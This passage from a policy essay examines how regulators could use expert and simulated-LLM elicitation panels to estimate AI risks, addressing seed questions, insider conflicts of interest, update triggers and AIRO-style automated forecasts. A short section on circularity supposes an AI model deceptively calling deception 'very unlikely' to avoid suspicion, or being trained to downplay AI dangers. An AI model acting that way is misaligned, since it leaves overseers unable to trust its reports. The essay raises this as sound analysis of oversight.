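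A panel member could also score well on questions about disasters by always answering "almost certainly not", until a disaster happened. The no-change rule did well in the tournament partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. On questions about benchmarks, always expecting rapid progress has lately worked well. A mixed set of questions would at least reveal who relies on either habit.

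Organisers can test experts on events somewhat closer to rare harms by asking about the same kind of event at several sizes. For example, they could ask how many AI-assisted intrusions a named database will list next year with losses above $1 million, $10 million and $100 million. If the true counts were 200, 20 and 2, the first two would give a fair test of each expert, and the third a rough one. Doing well on all three would be some reason to trust an expert's forecasts about losses of $1 billion, but not about a disaster with a different cause, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control.

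The next large group of tournament questions, including some about public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons, resolves in 2030. The results will show whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it equally unclear how far AI forecasters' skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds of questions.

### Protocols that do without seed questions

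Most elicitations don't use seed questions to weight experts' judgments. SHELF, Delphi, the Medical Research Council's protocol and the SSHAC process all work without them, as did EPA's study of fine particles. If nuclear and environmental regulators can do without seed questions, a lack of good ones for AI is no reason to give up on elicitation.

Seed questions also take up experts' time. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that about 20 questions a day is a reasonable load, so ten seed questions would take half a day from people who are already hard to recruit. SaferAI's ransomware panel, whose members each had to make 50 estimates, is unlikely to have welcomed more.

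This is a good answer to the claim that elicitation requires performance weighting, but it doesn't answer the worry behind premise 4. If a panel never faces a question with a known answer, outsiders can't tell whether its ranges are too narrow. Protocols that rely on consensus also need questions with known answers. Hanea and colleagues describe a study in which three experts using SHELF reached a better joint answer than any of them had given alone. The organisers could tell only because they had the true values.

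Guidance could therefore require seed questions as a check without requiring organisers to weight experts by their answers. Organisers would choose about ten questions on different topics before the panel meets, and publish how often the experts' ranges contained the true values. They would report the equally weighted result first, and add the performance-weighted result if the seed questions were close enough to the real ones. This approach is practical now for forecasts of AI capabilities. For misuse, it would depend on a small number of trials and on better incident records. For loss of control, where no close seed questions exist, the report should state that nobody has tested the panel on anything similar.

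The AI Office could start building a better supply of test questions from the forecasts that companies must already give it under the EU Code. But if a company forecasts when it will reach the next tier for each of four kinds of risk, and reaches a new tier in each about every 18 months, it would have only eight resolved forecasts after three years. By the classical model's standards, eight is barely enough to distinguish a well-calibrated company from an overconfident one, and only if each forecast included percentiles that the office could score.

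## Conflicts of interest among AI company insiders

A regulator has to choose a panel long before a company's forecasts have a track record that the regulator can check. Premise 5 is that such a panel can be both informed and independent. This is difficult because the people who know an unreleased model best work for the company that built it, and AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares.

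Those shares can be worth a lot. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 and fell closer to $1 trillion within ten days. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the end of that first day would have about $570,000 left if the company's value fell to $1 trillion. Someone with that much at stake may find it hard to judge calmly whether the company's next model is too dangerous to release.

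### How an interest can raise or lower an estimate

Financial interests are the most obvious conflict, but they don't always bias forecasts in the same direction. A shareholder gains from a low estimate of risk if it lets the company release a model without expensive safeguards. The same shareholder may gain from a forecast that powerful AI will arrive early, because investors will then expect better products soon. Warnings can also help a company commercially if they lead to strict rules, which may burden smaller rivals more. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The wording alone doesn't show whether the warning reflects sincere concern, legal caution or both.

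An employee who owns no shares may still be reluctant to contradict colleagues. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of how chief executive Dario Amodei has shaped a set of beliefs at Anthropic through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff. Even if correct, shared beliefs make people's estimates less independent. If the errors in ten employees' estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging the estimates reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.8 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

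People also tend to defend what they have said in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Coxon presumably knows more about the company's models than most outsiders do, but would find it awkward to tell a panel that the risk is small. It would be just as awkward for a chief executive who has predicted transformative AI within a few years to give a panel a much later date.

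Selection into the field can bias a panel even if every member is honest and has no money at stake. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, so many of them probably worried about AI before they joined. Resignations can bias a panel in the opposite direction. Suppose 90 employees put a risk at 5% and ten put it at 50%, for an average of 9.5%. If the ten leave in protest, the average falls to 5% without anyone changing their mind.

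Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. Campaigners need public concern to attract supporters, and independent researchers may depend on funders with strong views about AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler also co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and so has a professional interest in demand for them. That doesn't make the remark wrong, but a rule that covered only company employees would miss such interests.

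### What the nuclear guidance requires

The NRC asks for experts who speak for themselves and are free of conflicts "to the extent practical". It tells organisers to consider conflicts before they choose anyone and to disclose even the appearance of one. Experts must also agree to let the organisers publicly identify them with their judgments. The reviewers who follow the work must meet the same criteria.

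The agency's more detailed advice is stricter. It says organisers should not elicit judgments from people who work for, or receive substantive support from, a company that holds or seeks an NRC licence, unless their knowledge is unique in the field. The NRC also repeats earlier advice, given for studies of nuclear waste repositories, to ask every candidate for a written statement of possible conflicts. These include close working relationships with people on the project and professional views that no contrary evidence could change.

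That last category could include an AI researcher who is certain of doom or one who is certain it's impossible. A strong opinion alone shouldn't disqualify anyone, because a panel needs to hear the range of views. Organisers could ask candidates what evidence would make them double or halve their estimate, and be wary of anyone who can't think of any.

The exception for unique knowledge would be too generous for frontier AI. Before a release, nearly everyone who has worked with a model at length works for its developer, so the developer could claim the exception for all of its nominees. The drafters could narrow the exception by putting test scores, training plans and records of the model's behaviour in the evidence file, where every expert can read them. An employee's knowledge would then count as unique only if the panel still lacked it after reading the file, as with an engineer's sense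 of which of the model's failures would be easy to fix.

### Letting insiders inform a panel without setting its numbers

A panel on AI could borrow the division of roles from the earthquake rules and use that engineer as a proponent, a role that doesn't require neutrality. The engineer would argue that the failures are easy to fix, and a critic would argue that they aren't. Evaluators with no ties to the company would question both and then write down their own probabilities.

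Anyone who borrows these terms has to check which document they come from, because the definitions differ. In the NRC's 2024 guidance, "proponent experts" give estimates, which others then combine. "Resource experts" give no estimates, but present data or a model to the panel, explain its limits and answer questions. A rule that let AI company staff serve only as proponents would therefore bar them from giving estimates under the 1997 definition but allow it under the 2024 one.

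An insider who gives no estimate can still influence the result by choosing which evidence to present. If a company has run 20 tests and its employee presents only the 12 that the model failed, honest evaluators will underestimate what the model can do. The nuclear guidance requires resource experts to disclose caveats, assumptions and limitations. Guidance for AI should also require a list of every relevant test the company has run, including those it didn't finish.

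Insiders can also sway a discussion because of who they are. In the NRC's trial project on reactor accidents, the agency's own specialists attended as observers but joined the debate about what "common cause failure" meant, and the experts felt pressure from them. An engineer who has used a model that nobody else in the room has seen might have even more influence. The NRC suggests letting observers speak only at set times, or giving a specialist the role of resource expert. It also warns that people find it hard to switch fully between roles, so the same engineer shouldn't present evidence and then give estimates.

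### How far insiders' forecasts differ

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a large study published by Anthropic, compares the company's staff with US adults. Both groups answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. They had similar views of what AI could already do, but their expectations for 2030 differed widely.

| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
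|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of the respondent's current work | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of the respondent's working time that AI could cover | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| US economic growth implied by the median respondent's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

These figures come from two surveys with different methods. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the research, explains that 10,980 adults answered through an opt-in online panel and that the analysts weighted their answers to match the US population. The 1,334 employees came from all departments and answered an internal poll, which the analysts did not weight. They amount to roughly a quarter of the company's current staff of more than 5,000, so they may not be typical of it.

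Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysts left those answers out. If they had counted them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% would have fallen to between 31% and 34%, widening the gap of 52 percentage points. In a repeat survey of US adults in September, the figure rose to 44%, which is still far too low to close the gap.

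The 91% is a share of people, not a probability. If every employee thought there was a 60% chance of AI reaching that level by 2030, all of them might say they expected it. A panel would need each person's probability to know how confident the staff are.

A gap this large could reflect bias, but it could also reflect what employees see at work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They also found that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. On tasks that suit AI, 59% of staff said it cut the time to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. People with that experience have a reason to expect more from AI, though Anthropic published both reports and has an interest in showing that its products are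 useful.

The questions about people's own work also concern different jobs, so a programmer who expects AI to cover 75% of programming and a nurse who expects it to cover 28% of nursing could both be right. The question about a Nobel-level discovery allows a better comparison because everyone is forecasting the same event, even if they disagree about what would qualify.

Sacher and colleagues found that, among both AI company staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups, so staff and the public seem to reason alike about jobs and differ mainly on how capable AI will become. Staff may expect more capable AI because they know more or because they share the same excessive optimism, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

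For choosing a panel, it would be more useful to compare insiders with outside specialists than with the public, because AI experts in general differ from the public. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73% of experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the US public. Some of the gap in Anthropic's surveys may therefore come from working in the field rather than for the company. High expectations have also been closer to the truth in the past, as on the AI questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

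An experiment could show how much of the gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates comes from insiders having more information. Suppose a company's staff put the chance of reaching a risk tier within a year at 60%, and 20 outside experts put it at 30%. The organisers show the company's confidential evidence to ten of the outsiders, chosen at random, and then ask all 20 again. If those ten raise their estimate to 55% and the others stay at 30%, information explains most of the gap. If the ten barely change their estimate, the staff are either biased or know something that the confidential evidence doesn't convey. Nobody seems to have run this experiment for an AI risk panel.

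### Remedies for a conflicted panel

The simplest remedy is recusal, where people with a conflict take no part. It works well if the evidence is public or the company has handed it over, but otherwise the panel loses its best-informed members. Recusal also does little about selection bias, because many people who study AI risk chose the field partly because of their views on that risk.

Disclosure is easy and keeps experts with conflicts on the panel, but a reader who learns that three of eight experts own shares in AI companies still doesn't know how far to adjust the result. Organisers can help by publishing the result with and without those three. Suppose the shareholders put a risk at 1%, 1% and 2%, and the other five experts put it at 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%. The median is 5% with the shareholders and 8% without them. If safeguards are required from 7%, the decision depends on whether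 the shareholders are included, and the regulator should examine their reasons closely. If safeguards are required from 3%, the conflict doesn't affect the decision because both medians are above the threshold.

Anonymity protects an employee who wants to give a higher estimate than management would like. It doesn't remove the financial interest, since a low estimate can raise the value of the employee's shares even if nobody knows who gave it. Anonymity also conflicts with the NRC's requirement that experts let organisers identify them with their judgments. Organisers could compromise by publishing the panel's names and interests in one list and the estimates in another, without linking them. On a panel of seven, colleagues might still recognise someone from the reasons given for an estimate.

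Organisers can also balance company staff with critics, and use the median to limit the effect of a few extreme answers. But the median still depends on who is on the panel. If two employees say 1%, two campaigners say 40%, and three other experts say 5%, 8% and 10%, the median is 8%. Adding a third employee who also says 1% would lower it to 6.5%.

Giving outsiders confidential access is more promising, because it is easier to inform an independent expert than to make an employee independent. Jackson and colleagues call for independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, which would give different audiences different amounts of detail. The nuclear trials show that access takes time to arrange. In the reactor accident project, important design information arrived only about a week before the experts' interviews. Plant staff had to find and compile such information and then get approval to release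 it, and approval alone could take two weeks or longer. An AI company might launch its model in that time, so organisers should agree on access well before a release.

Relying on a company for access can also create a conflict of interest, because a researcher who needs permission to study the company's next model may hesitate to publish an unwelcome risk estimate for the current one. The regulator should therefore decide who gets access and who keeps it.

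Randomly assigning evaluators prevents companies from shopping for a friendly one. Suppose five qualified organisations would honestly put a risk at 4%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 16%. A company that can choose will hire the first, and the others will learn that low estimates win business. If the regulator draws one at random, the expected estimate is 10% and none of them can win work by giving a low estimate. A single draw could still produce 4% or 16%, so the regulator might draw two or three organisations and publish each estimate. Random assignment doesn't help if all five share a blind spot, or if their staff all hope to work for AI companies later.

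Premise 5 therefore depends mostly on whether independent experts have access to the evidence. An independent panel that sees it in time can know much of what insiders know, and insiders can explain the rest without giving estimates. Without that access, a regulator has to choose between informed people with a stake in the outcome and independent people who are partly guessing. The choice matters less for questions about how attackers behave or how well hospitals would cope with an outbreak, because AI company staff have no special knowledge of either.

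### When a company's own forecast costs it money

Suppose a regulator requires a company to spend $50 million on safeguards now if it sees at least a 50% chance of reaching the next risk tier within a year. A company that privately puts the chance at 60% can avoid the expense by reporting 49%. The outcome won't expose the lie, because an honest forecast of 49% is compatible with either result.

The regulator could try to encourage honest reporting by fining companies in proportion to their Brier scores. A company that believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when it reports *p*. But if a company believes the probability is 60%, reporting 49% adds only 0.11², or 0.0121, to its expected score. To outweigh a saving of $50 million, the fine for a score of 1 would have to be more than $4.1 billion. No sensible regulator would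 set such a fine, because even an honest company, with an expected score of 0.24, would expect to pay about $990 million.

Pooling and anonymising forecasts, as the EU's AI Office has considered, would remove much of this temptation if no duty depended on the answers. A company could admit that it expected to reach a tier early without alarming investors or tipping off rivals. If the pooled average triggered duties for every company, however, some of the temptation would return. One company out of ten that cut its forecast by 11 points would lower the average by only 1.1 points, so it would gain little by acting alone. But all ten would have the same incentive, and if they all cut their forecasts by 11 points, the average and the median would both fall by 11 points, so switching to the median wouldn't help.

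Anonymity also prevents the public from comparing what a company tells the regulator with what it tells investors. The AI Office could still make that comparison if it kept the names. A company that promises shareholders an automated AI researcher next year, but tells the Office it forecasts the next tier for AI research to be three years away, should have to explain the difference.

The rule would be safer if the $50 million requirement started when a test result exceeded a set threshold, or when an outside panel with access to the company's evidence put the chance above 50%, rather than when the company's own forecast did. The company would still submit its forecast, which the regulator could use for planning and score later. If the trigger is a test, the rule would also have to say when the company must run it, or the company could avoid the cost by testing late.

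## Keeping estimates current as AI changes

Premise 6 is that the results of an elicitation stay valid long enough to use. That is a fairly safe assumption for earthquake hazard, but AI developers now replace their most capable models within months, so even an estimate from an informed, independent panel can be out of date by the time a regulator reads it.

### Slow panels and short-lived models

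Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. Murray and colleagues say SaferAI's two-round process takes "weeks or months", and EPA's task force allowed eight months to two years for a full elicitation.

A leading model can be replaced in less time than that. On 10 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting project on four of the most capable models available, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. A panel that started studying Fable 5.1 on 10 September and took four months would report in January, two months after the newer model came out.

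Human panels can work faster. The institute's standing panel, LEAP, answered its spring 2026 survey in three weeks, because the institute had already recruited the participants and didn't hold interviews or workshops. A regulator could also recruit and train experts, and agree with companies on access to evidence, before a new model arrives. The panel would then only have to study the evidence, give estimates and discuss them.

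### Some forecasts age faster than others

In that survey, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Participants used the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A regulator who relied on the older averages would have been off by less than half a level.

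Individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some may have learned something new, while others may just have answered the same question differently on another day. Organisers could tell these apart by asking participants what evidence changed their minds, and by repeating a few questions on which there has been no news.

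The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree it exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these medians gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Because the forecast is spread over decades, a single new model is unlikely to make it useless.

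A year-end forecast can become outdated within days. Before the same survey closed, one METR test result had nearly reached the experts' end-of-2026 forecast for software tasks.

An estimate can also last longer if it refers to a capability instead of a named model. SaferAI's estimates, for example, cover any AI that can solve a given hacking task. But they don't cover AIs more capable than one that solves every task in the benchmark, and they still become outdated as companies improve their defences. The baseline also gets harder to update. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers use AI in less obvious ways.

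### When the trend itself changes

Experts often forecast AI by extending a trend, so their estimates can go out of date when the trend changes. In 2026, the trend changed on some of the measures they were using but not on others.

In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

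*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of figures for 13 models (Cotra, Denain, et al., 2026), shows the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it would have in more than five years at the old rate. A panel that met in January and assumed steady progress in pretraining would have been badly wrong by November.

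The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed progress then arrived all at once, which would make the fast fall mostly a one-off recovery. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have included it among its explanations. A panel that extended the new line to 2028 could make the opposite mistake to the January panel.

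Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on development.

Two broader capability indexes, ECI and MCI, didn't show the same break from trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work on a problem. Growth in the indexes may also have sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics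 and attributed it to models trained to reason at length before answering.

Organisers can work out which estimates to check without settling this argument, but only if they recorded which trend each expert used. An expert whose forecast relied on steady progress in pretraining should review it, while a forecast that relied on one of the capability indexes may still hold.

Loss could also give a panel more time. Kaplan notes that it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If a company told its regulator about an unexpectedly low loss, the panel could start work before training finished.

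### How nuclear regulators decide whether a study is out of date

The NRC calls an earthquake study a "snapshot in time" and has a procedure for checking whether it is still valid. A small team first does a Level 1 study, the least demanding of four levels, using any new data, models and methods. At least two reviewers follow the work. The team then compares the new study with the old one on six points, most of which have a rough equivalent for AI.

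| What the nuclear team compares | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Data, models and methods | New test results, trials and incident reports |
| Inputs to the hazard calculation | Estimates for each step of an attack |
| Mean hazard | Expected yearly loss, or the chance of reaching a risk tier |
| Technical basis | The experts' reasons |
| New hazard against the plant's design | New estimate against the safeguards already in place |
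| New risk against the target | New estimate against the risk the regulator will accept |

The team has to check the technical basis of an estimate even if the final number hasn't changed. Suppose a panel estimates that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed 2% of the time, which gives 20 successful attacks. New evidence then suggests 4,000 attempts and a 0.5% success rate. The total is still 20, but a company that had planned for 1,000 attempts might now need different defences.

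After the comparison, the owner may replace the study, revise the parts that new evidence affects, adapt a regional study to one site, correct an error in the documents, or leave the study unchanged. Replacing a study takes a full Level 3 or 4 process, while a small revision may need only Level 2. A new AI model may change the estimates for only some steps of an attack, so a panel could reconsider those estimates and keep the rest, as long as it checks whether the changes affect other steps.

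The NRC gives no explicit rule for how big a difference must be to count as significant. It relies on expert judgment and a full record of the reasons. An AI regulator could be more specific by linking the test to a decision. For example, if a company must add safeguards when a risk reaches 5%, follow-up can wait when a quick check moves the estimate from 1% to 2%, but not when an equal change from 4% to 5% brings it to the threshold.

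Nuclear practice also includes scheduled reviews. The US Department of Energy requires a review of natural hazard assessments for its nuclear facilities at least every ten years, though the review may conclude that no new study is needed. Over that period, the hazard from AI changes along with scientists' knowledge of it, whereas for earthquakes usually only the knowledge changes.

### Calendar dates, triggers or both

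The specialists at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues didn't agree on how often to update an AI risk model, but they generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt updates and that a fixed schedule alone wouldn't be enough. Their triggers included a much more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign, a new evaluation result and the failure of a core assumption. With fixed dates, organisers may update too late when AI changes quickly and waste effort when little has happened.

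Triggers also have weaknesses, because someone has to decide whether one has occurred, and a company could avoid an update by describing each release as a minor improvement. Suppose the rule calls for an update when a model scores at least 10 points more on a hacking test than the model before it. Six releases that each add 4 points would raise the score by 24 points without triggering an update. If the rule instead compared each model with the one the panel last assessed, the third release would trigger an update.

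Incident triggers work only if someone reports the incidents. They can also bias risk estimates upward, because organisers would reconvene the panel after every serious attack but not after a quiet year or a large improvement in defences. The triggers should therefore include evidence of lower risk. For example, if experts assumed that attackers could easily bypass a model's safeguards and later tests show that they can't, the panel should revisit its estimate.

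Organisers need a list of their assumptions to notice when one fails. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the experts are in it, then checking threat reports, incident databases and records of how attackers use AI models. Somebody also needs access to those records and the authority to act on them. A company can see how customers use its models, for instance, but an outside panel usually can't.

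Organisers should use triggers for most updates and set a deadline for the next review. Six months might suit a forecast of the next risk tier, and two years might suit an estimate of how many criminals would attempt an attack. These intervals are guesses, and organisers could adjust them after seeing how often a review changes a decision.

With these safeguards, premise 6 holds for many forecasts and for estimates tied to a stated capability. It is much weaker for a slow panel's judgment of the newest model. A quick check is essential in that case, and language models might be able to provide one.

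### A panel made of language models

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether a language model can play every part in a Delphi study. Their method gives copies of the same model five personas. For cybersecurity, these are a defence specialist, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer.

Each persona receives the same evidence and gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. Another copy of the model, acting as mediator, summarises the numbers and the main arguments for higher and lower answers without naming who made them. The personas then revise their estimates. People only have to define the question and supply the evidence.

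Nobody knows the true answers to most questions about risk, so Lorenz and Fritz used similar questions with known answers. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid one AI system's result at a time and had the personas predict it from the other systems' results. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98.

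The predictions were also fairly close to the true rates. They missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, whereas predicting the average of the other systems missed by 12 to 20. A high correlation alone doesn't show this accuracy, because a panel that always predicted half the true rate would have a correlation of 1.

However, the test is easier than it looks. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlation on two of the benchmarks fell below zero. Revealing the systems' names produced most of the improvement. The personas use relevant evidence, but much of their success may come from knowing which systems are generally stronger.

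On the third benchmark, BountyBench, the correlation was high partly because some types of task are easier than others. Within a single type, the average correlation was only 0.71.

The personas did worst on the CyberGym benchmark when the hidden system was better than any they had been shown. A regulator would face that situation with every new leading model. The benchmark tests also used a single round of estimates, so they provide little evidence on whether discussion between the personas improves accuracy.

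### How closely simulated panels match human ones

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human elicitations. In one, from SaferAI, two groups of experts had estimated how likely criminals are to develop working malware with AI of different strengths. GPT-5.1's answers differed from the first group's by an average of 5 percentage points. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the second group by at least 11.6 points on average. Agreement with one group of experts isn't strong evidence of accuracy when another group gives such different answers.

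The human experts also pointed out that one hacking puzzle had taken people a long time without being especially hard, a point the models may have missed. The models estimated a 51% to 61% chance of success for an AI that could solve the puzzle, while the human groups estimated 30% to 39%.

The second comparison used SaferAI's ransomware study, which Fritz co-authored. The simulated panels were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for quantities such as the number of attackers. They also gave much lower figures for the cost of a ransom than the humans did. The evidence sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five personas in each panel started from the product of these two figures, $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay.

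When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. They rightly present this as an advantage, because a rerun is easy and the personas' written reasons revealed the mistake, but they knew where to look from the human answers. Without those answers, they might have taken agreement among four out of five personas as confirmation.

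The third comparison was with a 2019 study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the language models' medians were about 65 millimetres, and the human experts' median was 120. Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 observations made after the study, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. Analysts can therefore update a simulated panel easily, but this result doesn't show that the new figures are better, since the first ones were already well below the experts' for 2050.

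Five personas also provide much less variety than five people. In the ransomware comparison, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after the summary. Lorenz and Fritz therefore consider the first-round spread and the disagreement between models better signs of uncertainty than the final spread among personas.

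SaferAI had already used simulated experts for the eight cyber scenarios that its human panel didn't cover. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and ran only one round of estimates, because in early trials a second round didn't noticeably improve them. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

SaferAI used both human and simulated experts for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were again close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities and total risk were lower, and the gap grew with task difficulty. They were also less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. But in Lorenz and Fritz's version, Opus 4.1 gave higher quantities than the human experts for the more capable AI. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model, so a regulator can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

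### Catastrophe forecasts that update every week

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) applies this kind of automation to catastrophic risk. Every week, each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute describes AIRO as a supplement to human elicitation.

AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family, and publishes the median of their forecasts. In September 2026, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the human experts' estimate. The individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. For a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, the figures were 8.5% for the models and 4.2% for the experts.

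A weekly forecast can change because the world has changed or because the forecasters have. Suppose the four models give estimates of 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, for a median of 6%. If a new model that estimates 8% replaces the one that estimates 1.5%, the median rises to 7.25%, even though there is no new information about the risk. The organisers could run the old and new models on the same day and publish the difference, so that readers don't mistake the effect of replacing a model for a change in the risk.

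AIRO also shows how organisers could prepare an update in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute had the models forecast the top score on the capabilities index for March 2027, and the median was 176. When each model assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the published figure of 0.47% to about 0.67%. If progress is that fast, the institute can check whether new forecasts rise by about that much.

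That would test the models' consistency but not their accuracy. AIRO's estimate of an AI catastrophe within twelve months was 0.01%. Even if the true chance were 1%, a hundred times higher, there would still be a 99% chance of no catastrophe that year. Rerunning a forecast every week adds no evidence about its accuracy on such rare events.

People also disagree about how far AI's good results on ordinary forecasting questions justify replacing human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticises press coverage of AI forecasting and argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion. But combining them would at least give a regulator two sources that are less likely to make the same errors.

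### Asking AI about the risk from AI

Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because the AI systems producing the estimates are built in much the same way as those being assessed. The term covers several different problems.

The AI forecasters may share errors. All four models in AIRO's first group came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and models trained on similar text may miss the same kinds of attack. They may also repeat published human forecasts, especially if they can search the web. If a model has access to an expert estimate of 2% for a risk and then produces an estimate of 3%, its estimate is not independent confirmation.

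Developers also have an interest in the answers their models give. A company could train its model to play down the dangers of AI, either deliberately or as a side effect of training it to sound reassuring. Using models from several companies helps, although the companies may share an interest in low estimates. A regulator could also download an open-weight model and use the same copy for years. Unannounced changes to the model then couldn't affect the estimates, though any bias it started with would remain. Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the leading models in Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests.

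The problem is worst for estimates of loss-of-control risk. Suppose a regulator asks a model how likely models like it are to deceive their operators, and the model answers "very unlikely". A trustworthy model might give this answer because it is true, but if a deceptive model would give it too, to avoid suspicion, the answer is no evidence either way. Estimates of ordinary ransomware risk raise this difficulty less, because analysts can compare them with incident data.

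Public acceptance also matters. Jackson and colleagues note that policymakers may trust human experts more than AI, even where AI forecasts better. A company whose release is delayed because of a risk estimate would want to question whoever made it, and could reasonably object if the only forecasters were AI models built by its rivals. A human panel could answer for the estimate if it had read the models' reasons and adopted or rejected them.

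### Rules for simulated panels

Guidance could allow simulated panels to make quick checks but not final decisions. When a new model appears, analysts would give a simulated panel the old evidence and then the new evidence. If the estimate hardly moved and stayed far from any threshold, the human panel could wait for its next scheduled review. If it moved towards a threshold, the organisers would reconvene the human panel. A simulated panel can miss a real change, so the organisers should also reconvene the experts after a failed assumption or a serious incident, whatever the simulated estimate.

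SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine scenarios, far more than human experts could provide. For work on that scale, experts could answer a random sample of the questions to check the simulated panel. If they answered 20 out of 200 and the panel was usually several times too low on quantities, the organisers would know not to rely on its other quantities. The sample should be random because simulated panels do best on probabilities close to a known baseline, and a company could make its panel look good by checking only those.

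Reports should keep simulated and human estimates separate. If five human experts put a risk at 10% and analysts add twenty simulated experts who put it at 2%, the average falls to 3.6% even though the evidence has not changed. The analysts could have lowered the average further by adding more simulated experts.

The record should include the exact model version, the instructions, the evidence, every first-round answer and the number of runs, so that a company can't repeat the exercise until it gets a convenient result. Organisers should use models from at least two developers and show the results for each. They should test new versions before relying on them. Lorenz and Fritz tested none of the four models in AIRO's first group, so evidence about a simulated panel's accuracy can go out of date as quickly as the estimates the panel was meant to replace.

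## Who should write the rules, and how binding they should be

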